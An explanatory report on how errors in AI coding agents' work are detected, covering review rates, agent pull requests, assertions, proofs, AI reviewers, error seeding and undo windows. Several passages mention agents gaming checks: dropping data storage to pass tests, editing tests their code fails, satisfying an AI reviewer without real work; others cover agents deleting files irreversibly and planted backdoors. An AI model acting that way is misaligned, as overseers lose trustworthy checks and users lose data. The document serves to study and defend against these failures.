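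At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of one program's design and code found 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements (82%). Later testing found the other eight, and no more surfaced in six months of use. About half of the errors the inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. The study covered a single program and had no comparison group. The Aetna team covered 539 statements an hour in its code meetings, more than three times the rate above, so a safe pace depends on the code.

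*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) tested how pace affected reviews in two sets of 371 and 246 programs, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. Pace mattered even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. Someone reviewing an agent's code may need to go more slowly, since they didn't write it and may not know what each part is for.

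At the recommended 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes ten hours to review. Someone who approves it after half an hour has read 4,000 lines an hour. At the recommended rate, they would have covered only 100 lines, or 5% of the change. A four-person team working at the IBM rates would need about 117 person-hours to prepare and meet, excluding corrections.

Programmers often cite a study of code reviews at Cisco, run by a company that sells code-review software. In its write-up on CMCrossroads, the company recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and at less than 500 lines an hour. The study measured how many defects reviewers found per line but not how many there were to find, which weakens the evidence for these limits. If large changes contained more routine code, reviewers would have found fewer defects per line even if they had read just as carefully.

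### What everyday reviews achieve

Most companies have replaced inspection meetings with quick reviews in a software tool. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments. Participants said the main purpose of reviews was finding defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge through the team and produced alternative solutions. Understanding the change was the key task, and the available tools did little to help.

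Google makes code review easier by keeping changes small. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 9 million reviewed changes, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44. A change typically had one reviewer, and the median change was about 24 lines, which takes about seven minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. The study shows that a large company can work this way, but it did not measure how many defects reviewers missed.

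Reviewers may not give equal attention to every part of even a small change. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found in *First Come First Served* that files later in the list receive fewer comments. They then asked 106 people to review a change of about 250 lines in five files, with one defect planted in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

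| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Some customers did not get their discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| The program charged the wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the shipping defect could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet about three-quarters thought position had not affected whether they found the defects. Thirty participants found neither defect, even though the change was short enough to review in one sitting, so position was not the only problem.

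*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and the files may have differed in other ways. Pull request size had a larger effect on comments. Each additional file cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut them by about 60%. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on the most difficult files, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how many defects a review prevents.

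### How people review agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests received no review at all. This figure depends heavily on which projects it includes. Their counts give the following shares:

| Who reviewed the pull request | Agent pull requests, all projects | Agent pull requests, projects that also had human ones | Human pull requests, same projects |
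|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI reviewers | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the same projects, people reviewed agent and human pull requests about equally often, but about 26% of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. Both figures still include remarks such as "thanks".

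*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, while in 21.5% of human pull requests it was the author. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

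A recorded approval may not show who looked at the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies a company where agents acted through people's accounts, which makes the company's approval records harder to interpret.

Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests were merged several times faster than human ones and received less discussion per changed line. Results from earlier studies conflict on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, so size alone may not explain the faster merging.

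Reviewers do find problems. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites Haider and Zimmermann's study of 19,450 comments on agent pull requests. According to Farrag, the most common topic in those comments was whether the code worked correctly. Neither study shows what share of the defects reviewers caught. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more faults or that people checked it more carefully.

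Rejection rates don't measure this either, because a rejected fix may have been correct. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which people rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed. In another study that Farrag cites, most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or it failed automatic tests.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, and sorted all the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

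| Measure | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, first and second half of each person's reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approvals, least and most experienced tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review, least and most experienced tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and the size of the pull requests hardly changed. In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The longer times probably come from pull requests waiting in a queue rather than from people reading more slowly.

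Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more work but inspected it just as thoroughly. Comments are a weak measure of inspection, though. If the agents' code improved, or reviewers learned to give agents better tasks, reviewers would find less to criticize, so they would approve more and comment less even if they inspected the work just as thoroughly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time.

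Agarwal and colleagues note that their own data show the opposite trend, toward more human review. Both findings could be true, because they count how many merged changes get any human review, while Yu and colleagues measure what individual reviewers do, mostly in an earlier period. A project could start reviewing nearly everything while each reviewer looks less closely. A team could test for this by planting a few known defects in both early and late reviews.

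### Making a change easier to review

One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that working without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review". An agent can avoid this by giving each change one purpose. For the gym's billing system, it could deliver three pull requests:

1. Move the existing code that reads charges into a separate function, without changing any result.
2. Add the new billing rules and their tests.
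3. Make the monthly statements use the new function.

The first is a *refactoring*, reorganizing code without changing what it does. The reviewer only has to check that every total stays the same, and any difference is a mistake. If the agent also added the refund rule in that pull request, some totals should change, and the reviewer would have to work out which ones.

In the second pull request, the agent should show the tests beside the code they check. Fregnan and colleagues found that test files receive fewer comments than other files, even after accounting for their position. The agent's mistaken test expects a total of $60 after a full refund. A reviewer is more likely to question that number if it appears directly below the refund rule than twenty files away.

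The agent can also put the riskiest files first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an experiment in which software predicted which files would need comments or revisions and moved them up the list. The 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments than when the files were in alphabetical order, and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention. This supports reordering, but more comments do not necessarily mean fewer missed defects.

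An agent that chooses the order of files in a diff could make some errors harder to find. If it starts with the code it is least sure about, a refund rule it has confidently misread may end up last, where reviewers look least. It is safer to order files by how much harm an error could do, starting with code that charges customers, deletes data or grants access. The refund rule would then come near the top however confident the agent was.

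File order has the most direct evidence among these practices because researchers have tested it in experiments. In a survey by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order the best, and many wanted related files shown together. The case for small changes rests mostly on observed reading rates and on the lower odds of comments in large pull requests. DX's *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review?* reports that a change's size and description are key to how easy it is to review, but easier review does not necessarily mean that reviewers find more defects. Separating refactoring from new behavior and showing tests beside code rest more on reasoning and on reviewers' preferences.

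### What splitting costs

If a 2,000-line change takes ten hours to read, dividing it into ten parts does not reduce that time, but the reviewer can start sooner. Suppose an agent writes the code at a steady pace over five days. A mistake will be 2.5 days old on average when the review starts if the reviewer waits until the end, but half a day old if someone reviews each day's work that evening. With daily review, less of the later work will depend on the mistake.

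The main objection to splitting a change is that it multiplies the number of reviews. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to recall the context each time, ten reviews take over two hours longer than one. Waiting can add much more time. If the agent stops until someone approves each part, and each part waits 13.5 hours (the later median in the study by Yu and colleagues), the ten waits add up to 135 hours. If the agent keeps working while it waits, it might build the second part on a mistake in the first.

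Splitting can also hide how the parts interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a reviewer may see a mistake only by looking at both parts of a pair. The gym's new billing function might be correct by itself, and the forecast might be correct with the old function, but the two together would subtract refunds twice.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy found some support for this concern. Files in pull requests of about ten files were the least likely to need later bug fixes, and files in very small or very large pull requests were more likely to need them. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Developers may also make many of their smallest changes to code that already causes trouble, so the result doesn't show that combining small changes would prevent bugs.

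A reasonable compromise is to split changes by purpose instead of aiming for the fewest possible lines, and then to finish by reviewing the points where the parts meet. For this, software can list every place that uses a changed function, including places nobody edited. The gym's forecast would appear on the list, and a reviewer could check how it treats refunds. This takes far less time than rereading all 2,000 lines.

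### When there is too much code to read

Some teams now produce more code than anyone can read carefully. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At 200 lines an hour, reading all of it would take 50 to 100 hours a week. *Who Approved This?* cites Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review.

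Practitioners disagree about what people should do instead. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyze 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review. One writer told developers, "You are no longer reading every line. You are now an auditor." Others feared that a team that checks only results would lose the understanding it needs to repair or extend its software. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from these opinions and present it for others to test.

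Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not realistically review its code. She approved the agents' proposals, tried each change in a private copy of the system, and decided what to release. This worked well for pages and features she could see, but much less well for hidden functions such as backups, where several monitors confirmed that steps had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. The study covered a single case with no comparison, so it can't show whether reading the code would have reduced defects.

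People can still read the code where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose an agent writes 15,000 lines a week and a reviewer has ten hours, enough to read 2,000 of them, or 13%. A reviewer who picks lines at random and catches half of the errors in them will find about 7% of the serious errors. If the reviewer instead reads the code for payments, permissions and deletion, and half of the serious errors are there, they will find about 25%. That is almost four times as many, but three-quarters still get through, so the team also needs automatic checks.

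### Documents, spreadsheets and data analysis

The same ideas apply to other kinds of work, although the reading rates do not. IBM's inspection process also covered test plans and user manuals. Tracked changes in a document work like a diff and have the same blind spots. If an agent changes a contract's payment period from 30 to 60 days, tracked changes won't highlight an unedited clause that still imposes a late fee after 30 days.

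Changes to spreadsheets are harder to see because a cell normally displays a result, not the formula behind it. One edited exchange rate can also change hundreds of totals without altering any formula. A useful comparison would therefore list the inputs and formulas the agent edited, and separately the results that changed.

In data analysis, a single line of code that removes incomplete records can affect every figure in the report. The agent could show how many records each step removed, with a few examples. If a step meant to remove duplicates cuts 10,000 customers to 4,000, the reviewer has a reason to look closer, even if the code seems fine. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which analysts gained confidence in AI-assisted analyses by consulting several kinds of supporting material, so a reviewer may need the code, the data and the intermediate results together.

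## Automatic checks that make errors visible

A reviewer usually reads a change once, but an automatic check can run every time the code changes or the program runs. The check compares an actual result with the expected one and stops the work or alerts someone when they differ. Engineers call the source of the expected result an *oracle*.

Checking for crashes works as a test oracle for almost any program, because hardly any program should crash. No such general check can detect that a program failed to lower a member's total after a refund. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with mistakes of this kind, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave but rarely triggers the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding these mistakes with language models, and the simplest worked best.

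To catch the gym's refund defect, someone therefore has to supply the rule, an example of it, or a record that reflects it. In the original story, the agent wrote the wrong line on a Monday and a programmer noticed nine days later. Four kinds of check could have shortened that delay:

| Check | What someone has to supply | When it exposes the refund defect |
|---|---|---|
| A test with a charge and an equal refund | An example and its correct total | Monday, minutes after the agent writes the line |
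| A machine-checked proof | The refund rule, stated exactly | Monday, when the proof fails |
| An assertion inside the program | A condition that must always hold | Thursday, when the first refund goes through |
| A nightly comparison with the card company's records | A second record of the same payments | Thursday night |

### Tests and assertions

Tests run code on chosen inputs before anyone depends on it. They can expose an error within minutes, but only if one of those inputs triggers it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The modified database passed every test, but it would probably have failed one that saved a record, restarted the database and read the record back.

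An *assertion* is a condition that a program checks while it runs. The billing function could include this one:

```python
assert total == approved_charges - refunds
```

If the assertion's condition is false, the program stops before it saves the total. Assertions run on real data, so they can catch cases that nobody thought to test. This assertion works only if the program adds up the refunds separately from the faulty loop.

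The *fail-fast* principle is to stop at the first sign of an error. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, explains how Tandem, a computer manufacturer, used it in machines that had to keep running when parts broke. Each part either worked correctly or stopped. Programs checked their inputs, intermediate results, outputs and stored data, and signaled a failure as soon as they found an error. Gray noted that such software has "small fault detection latency", meaning that it detects faults soon after they occur.

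In Tandem's machines, a spare part took over within seconds, so stopping did little harm, but a stopped agent run may wait hours for a person. Dividing the work into separate units reduces the harm from a stop. If one member's total fails the assertion, the gym can hold back that member's statement and send the others.

A part that has stopped may be unable to report that it has stopped. Gray's solution was to have each part regularly send an "I AM ALIVE" message or reset a *watchdog timer*, which raises an alarm if the part doesn't reset it in time. This would expose a scheduled job that had stopped, but it would not have exposed the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague, because that agent was still active. In *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!*, Helland argues that cloud computing makes the fail-fast approach harder to apply, partly because of "gray failures", in which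 a component looks healthy to its monitor but does not work properly for its users.

Gray also suspected that most faults left in well-tested software were temporary, so restarting the program and trying again would usually work. But a misread refund rule gives the same wrong total every time, so a check that finds this kind of error should alert a person instead of retrying.

### Comparing records with reality

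Another kind of check compares a system's records with what actually happened. Every night, the gym's software could compare each member's total with the card company's list of charges and refunds. The card company's list would show a $60 refund to a member, while the gym's records would still show a total of $60.

This check doesn't depend on what caused the error, so it would also catch a failed transfer or a staff member's typing mistake. If the totals are compared once a day and the comparison always catches the error, the check finds it an average of half a day after the first wrong total. But it can't prevent that first wrong total, and it finds only disagreements. If the agent had sent the card company the same wrong amount that it saved in the gym's records, the check would have missed the error because the two amounts would match.

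Records can also differ for harmless reasons. A payment made just before midnight may appear in one list before the other. The gym could avoid most of these false alarms by reporting only differences that last more than a day, but this would delay the discovery of real errors by a day.

### What a proof covers

A proof about code covers every input that its assumptions allow, not just the inputs someone chose to test. Whoever writes the proof first states the required property exactly, in a *specification*, and then shows step by step that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this method suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

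In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail.

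EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned the expected outcomes of the fuzz tests into formal properties. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. They show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input smaller than 64 MB, which is more inputs than fuzzing could ever try. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a particular type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug.

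The gym's billing function could have a proof like this and still ignore refunds, because ignoring a refund doesn't crash anything. To catch the defect, the specification would have to state that the total always equals approved charges minus refunds. But an agent that had misread the rule might write a specification that also ignores refunds, then prove that its code meets it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and what to assume.

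Some programs pass automatic verification with almost no statement of what they should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The verifier had confirmed other things, such as that the programs would eventually finish. The programs may still have been correct, but passing the verifier did not show that they did what the task required.

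A specification can also be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any non-negative number, so a program passes even if it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

### One platform's checks and where they failed

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied shows how a large collection of checks works in practice. Its operator could not review the code herself, so she added checks as failures revealed the need for them:

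- Every change had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent, which had not seen the builder's conversation, then reviewed it.
- The operator sometimes had newly started agents audit larger parts of the system for problems that the normal reviews had missed.
- For difficult decisions, models from several companies answered the same question without seeing each other's answers.
- After confirming a failure, the operator had an agent fix it and look for similar problems elsewhere. Where appropriate, it also added a test.

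"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said. To check a test, she and her agents recreated the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the test failed.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with four outside lists of security concerns and requirements that hadn't been used to design them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). This shows that the collection was broad, but not that the platform was secure. They didn't count how many defects the checks and reviewing agents caught or missed.

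It does describe four failures of the checks themselves. The last column of the table suggests remedies, which the study did not test.

| What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors confirmed that steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed | Regularly restore a backup and open the records in it |
| An audit stopped running without reporting a failure | Use a watchdog timer that raises an alarm when no result arrives |
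| A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result | Compare the results with a list of all scheduled checks |
| A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it | Limit the number of repairs, then ask a person |

The third failure can inflate the pass rate. If 100 checks should run, 60 return a result and 57 of those pass, the reported pass rate is 95%, although only 57 of the 100 checks passed. Wu's audit of a personal assistant had a similar flaw, since it ignored checks that had crashed.

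The fourth did the most damage because it disrupted the platform's operation. A false alarm normally wastes a few minutes, but this monitor could act on its own false alarms. A new check should therefore send alerts without acting on them until the team knows how often it is wrong.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can look for errors that no one has written a test for. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to help people find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on all of its internal pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes this reviewer as a complement to monitoring agents' reasoning and actions.

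Detection rates vary between benchmarks. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) found that the best systems detected about a third of known defects. The two reproducible systems it tested could not run code or use other tools, which may have limited how many defects they found.

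Reviewers did much better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which includes 1,800 review tasks based on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Within its top five comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found afterward. Reviewers did worse on large pull requests that mixed different kinds of change.

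The 64.2% matters most for detection latency, because people found those bugs only after merging them. If the result holds in everyday work, an AI reviewer could point out nearly two-thirds of such bugs before the merge. The true share is probably lower, because the benchmark can't include bugs that no one has found yet, and those may be the hardest to see.

An AI code reviewer can avoid false alarms by making very few comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. Teams that judge a reviewer only by its comments will not notice what it misses. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI accepted some missed errors in return for fewer false alarms because it wanted developers to keep trusting the reviewer.

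Few of the AI-found security flaws checked so far have been false alarms. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that security firms examined 1,900 possible flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and confirmed 1,726 of them (91%). The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, of which the model rated 13 too high for severity and one too low. A team that worked through the flaws in order of severity rating would start with some that could wait.

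### Whether people act on the comments

A correct comment helps people find a mistake sooner only if someone reads it. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analyzed 53,086 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. People marked about 71% as resolved or said they had dealt with them. This probably overstates how many led to a correction, since a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. An earlier study that Cynthia and colleagues cite found that 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. ZenML reports that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments.

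Developers replied to only about 7% of unresolved comments. The most common reasons they gave for ignoring a comment were that the suggestion was wrong or that they had written the code that way on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also lists wordy comments and code authors who don't respond among the problems with AI review.

People were most likely to act on comments that included a suggested code change, and less likely to act on long or complex ones. For the refund defect, a good comment might be "a $60 charge and a $60 refund give a total of $60, but it should be zero", followed by the corrected line, which the developer could check in seconds.

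Fixing a problem can take much longer than finding it, even when people accept that the problem is real. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had told open-source projects about 5,087 security flaws that its models had found, and it knew of fixes for 629 (12%). Some projects had only just received the reports, but a team that adds AI reviewers still needs people with time to deal with the results.

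### Why a reviewer may share the worker's mistakes

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 of every 100 errors. If a second reviewer also catches 60%, and its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, only 16 errors get past both. But if it misses 30 of the 40 errors the first one missed, those 30 get through. The second reviewer's detection rate is 60% in both cases, so the team can discover the overlap only by comparing which errors each reviewer missed.

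The same problem arises between the agent that did the work and the agent that checks it. Two copies of one model may both treat refunds like cancellations. On the healthcare platform, the builder and its reviewers were all Claude models, and Ferris and Bonilla warn that these models may have had the same blind spots. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that OpenAI's reviewer and the agent that writes the code are both part of the same Codex model.

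Using a model from another company may help, but it isn't enough if both models receive the same misleading information. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that some reviewers missed bugs because they trusted a pull request's inaccurate description. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models write much less accurate tests when their instructions include incorrect code. If the gym's pull request description reads "refunds and cancelled charges don't count toward the total", a reviewer from any company may accept the faulty code as correct.

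An independent reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the agent it is checking. For the billing function, that means the manager's original request and the gym's refund policy. The reviewer should also be able to see the code beyond the change, since Trębacz reported that OpenAI's reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the diff. The reviewer can read the agent's explanation last, to see whether it accounts for any problems.

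Checking with a different method can be more independent than checking with a different model. The card company's records don't depend on how any model interprets the word "refund", and neither does a proof checker. But the gym's manager still has to confirm the rule used in the proof, because a model may have written that rule.

### When an agent writes the tests that judge it

An agent that writes its own tests can make the same mistake in them as in its code, or change a test that its code fails. The model in *Truthgate* disclosed such a change, but an agent that doesn't disclose one hides the error the test had exposed. Trębacz also warns that models may learn to satisfy an AI reviewer without doing the work properly.

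The usual remedy is to separate writing tests from writing code and have software enforce the separation. At the gym, one agent could write tests from the refund policy before the code exists. The agent that writes the code could run those tests but not edit them. If it thought a test was wrong, it could propose a change in a separate pull request for a person to review. Hiding some tests from the coding agent would also make it harder for that agent to write code that works only for the tested examples.

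Having separate agents write the specification and the code has limits if the agents share a model. Vempaty and colleagues built a system of seven agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, in which one agent wrote the specification and another wrote the code. Every verified program had at least one condition that referred to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The specification may have been wrong or incomplete in many of these cases, but the test results alone can't show that.

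The gym's manager could reduce this risk by reading only the expected results in the tests. "Charge $60, refund $60, total $0" is much easier to check than the code, and someone who can't program can check it.

### Measuring a check by planting errors

Teams can plant known errors to test automatic checks as well as human reviewers. Software engineers call this *error seeding* and also use it to estimate how many real errors remain.

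Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a large project. The checks find 15 of them, along with 30 real errors. The checks have found 75% of the planted errors, so if real errors are equally easy to find, the 30 are about 75% of the real ones:

30 ÷ (15/20) = 40

There are therefore about 40 real errors, 10 of them still undetected. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. A check that finds 15 of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate from 53% to 89%, which would leave about 4 to 26 real errors undetected.

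Assuming that real and planted errors are equally easy to find can cause a much larger mistake. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, which is also 75%, but only one of 12 resolved the defect that merged back-to-back classes. If a team plants errors like the first while its real errors are like the second, it will estimate from the 30 it has found that there are 40 real errors, when the estimate should be 360. It is safer to plant several kinds of error, including copies of past errors that went unnoticed for a long time, and to calculate a separate detection rate for each kind.

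Planted errors can also show whether a change to the work makes errors easier to see. Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment by Thomas Winninger in which a small AI model reviewed code containing 11 planted backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. It found six. After Winninger imposed strict coding rules and gave the model a small tool for reading documentation, it found 10. Eleven backdoors are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that how agents write code can matter as much as the choice of reviewer.

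Airports use planted errors in daily work. *Threat image projection* adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the software later tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are so rare that supervisors could not otherwise measure how many a screener would miss. Seeing threats more often may also help screeners stay alert. A similar approach increased both detection and false alarms in the laboratory experiments described earlier, but the effect at real checkpoints may differ.

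Planting errors measures only what a check misses. A reviewer that flagged every line would find all 20 planted errors, but it would be useless because it would flag every correct line too. To measure false alarms, the team also has to run the check on work it has good reason to believe is correct. To keep planted errors out of the released work, the team should plant them in a separate copy, or keep a list and confirm before release that it has removed every one.

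## Actions that can be undone

However good the checks are, people will discover some mistakes late. The harm then depends on whether anyone can still reverse what the agent did. A programmer can restore the old version of a file months after the gym's agent edits it, but if the agent emails every member a wrong statement, nobody can undo that once members have read it.

### What makes an action reversible

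*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore it without another person's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Some actions need no saved copy because they have a known inverse. For example, removing a member from a class list undoes adding them. For other actions, working out the undo afterward is risky. In an experiment in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), writing back an agent's saved instructions restored its original behavior. When the researchers hid the old instructions and asked a model to write an undo, the original behavior did not return. Neither method could take back answers the agent had already given to users.

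Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each:

| Class | Example at the gym | What undoing it takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read the refund policy | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | Edit a file under version control | Putting back the saved version | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Charge a member's card | Refunding the charge | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
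| Hard to recover | Pay the wrong supplier | The supplier's cooperation | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email one member's bank details to another | Nothing can undo it | Never act alone |

An action's name is often not enough to tell whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and then restored it. Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text from a richer editor.

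People can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, so a team that classifies its own tools should write those assumptions down.

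### How often agents take irreversible actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls in their coding sessions (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The patterns are a rough guide, because they can flag the harmless deletion of temporary files and miss a script that deletes important files but has an ordinary name.

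Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude judged each call from its context, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

At these rates, a run with 500 tool calls would contain about two to four irreversible actions. A person could carefully review each of those, but not all 500 calls. Agents could take irreversible actions more often than this, since 115 of the 536 tools (21%) are labeled irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's draft list.

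When agents harm files, the loss is often permanent. Among the public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that made clear what could be recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often an ordinary agent mistake is permanent.

### The undo window

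Undo helps only if someone discovers the error before the undo window closes. Suppose people take ten days on average to discover an error, and an undiscovered error has the same chance of discovery each day, however long it has lasted. Detection latency then has an exponential distribution, and a window of w days covers this share of errors:

1 − e^(−w/10)

A 7-day undo window covers about 50% of errors, and a 30-day window covers about 95%. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending would cover about one error in 29,000, so the delay helps only with slips that people notice as soon as they press send.

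Real latencies probably have a longer tail, because some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose people find 90% of errors after two days on average and the other 10% after 82 days. The overall average is still ten days, but the coverage changes:

| | Every error equally easy to find | 10% of errors hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a 7-day window | 50% | 88% |
| Covered by a 30-day window | 95% | 93% |
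| Covered by a 60-day window | 99.8% | 95% |
| Window needed to cover 99% | 46 days | 189 days |

When most errors are easy to find, a short window does better but a long one does worse. An error still undetected after 30 days is almost certainly a hard one, and finding it will take another 82 days on average. If a team uses its average latency to decide how long to keep backups, the errors it finds too late to undo will therefore be mainly the hard ones. Its slowest recorded discoveries are a better guide to how long backups need to last.

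The window for undoing an action opens when the action takes effect, which may be some time after the error began. The gym's wrong line of code went unnoticed for nine days, but it didn't affect any totals until the first refund, six days before the programmer noticed. A backup kept for seven days would still contain the correct totals.

### Ways to keep a way back

*Version control* saves each version of a file that someone records, so its undo window can last for years. But Git, the most widely used version-control program, covers only selected files inside a project, not files elsewhere on the computer or those the user has told it to ignore. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

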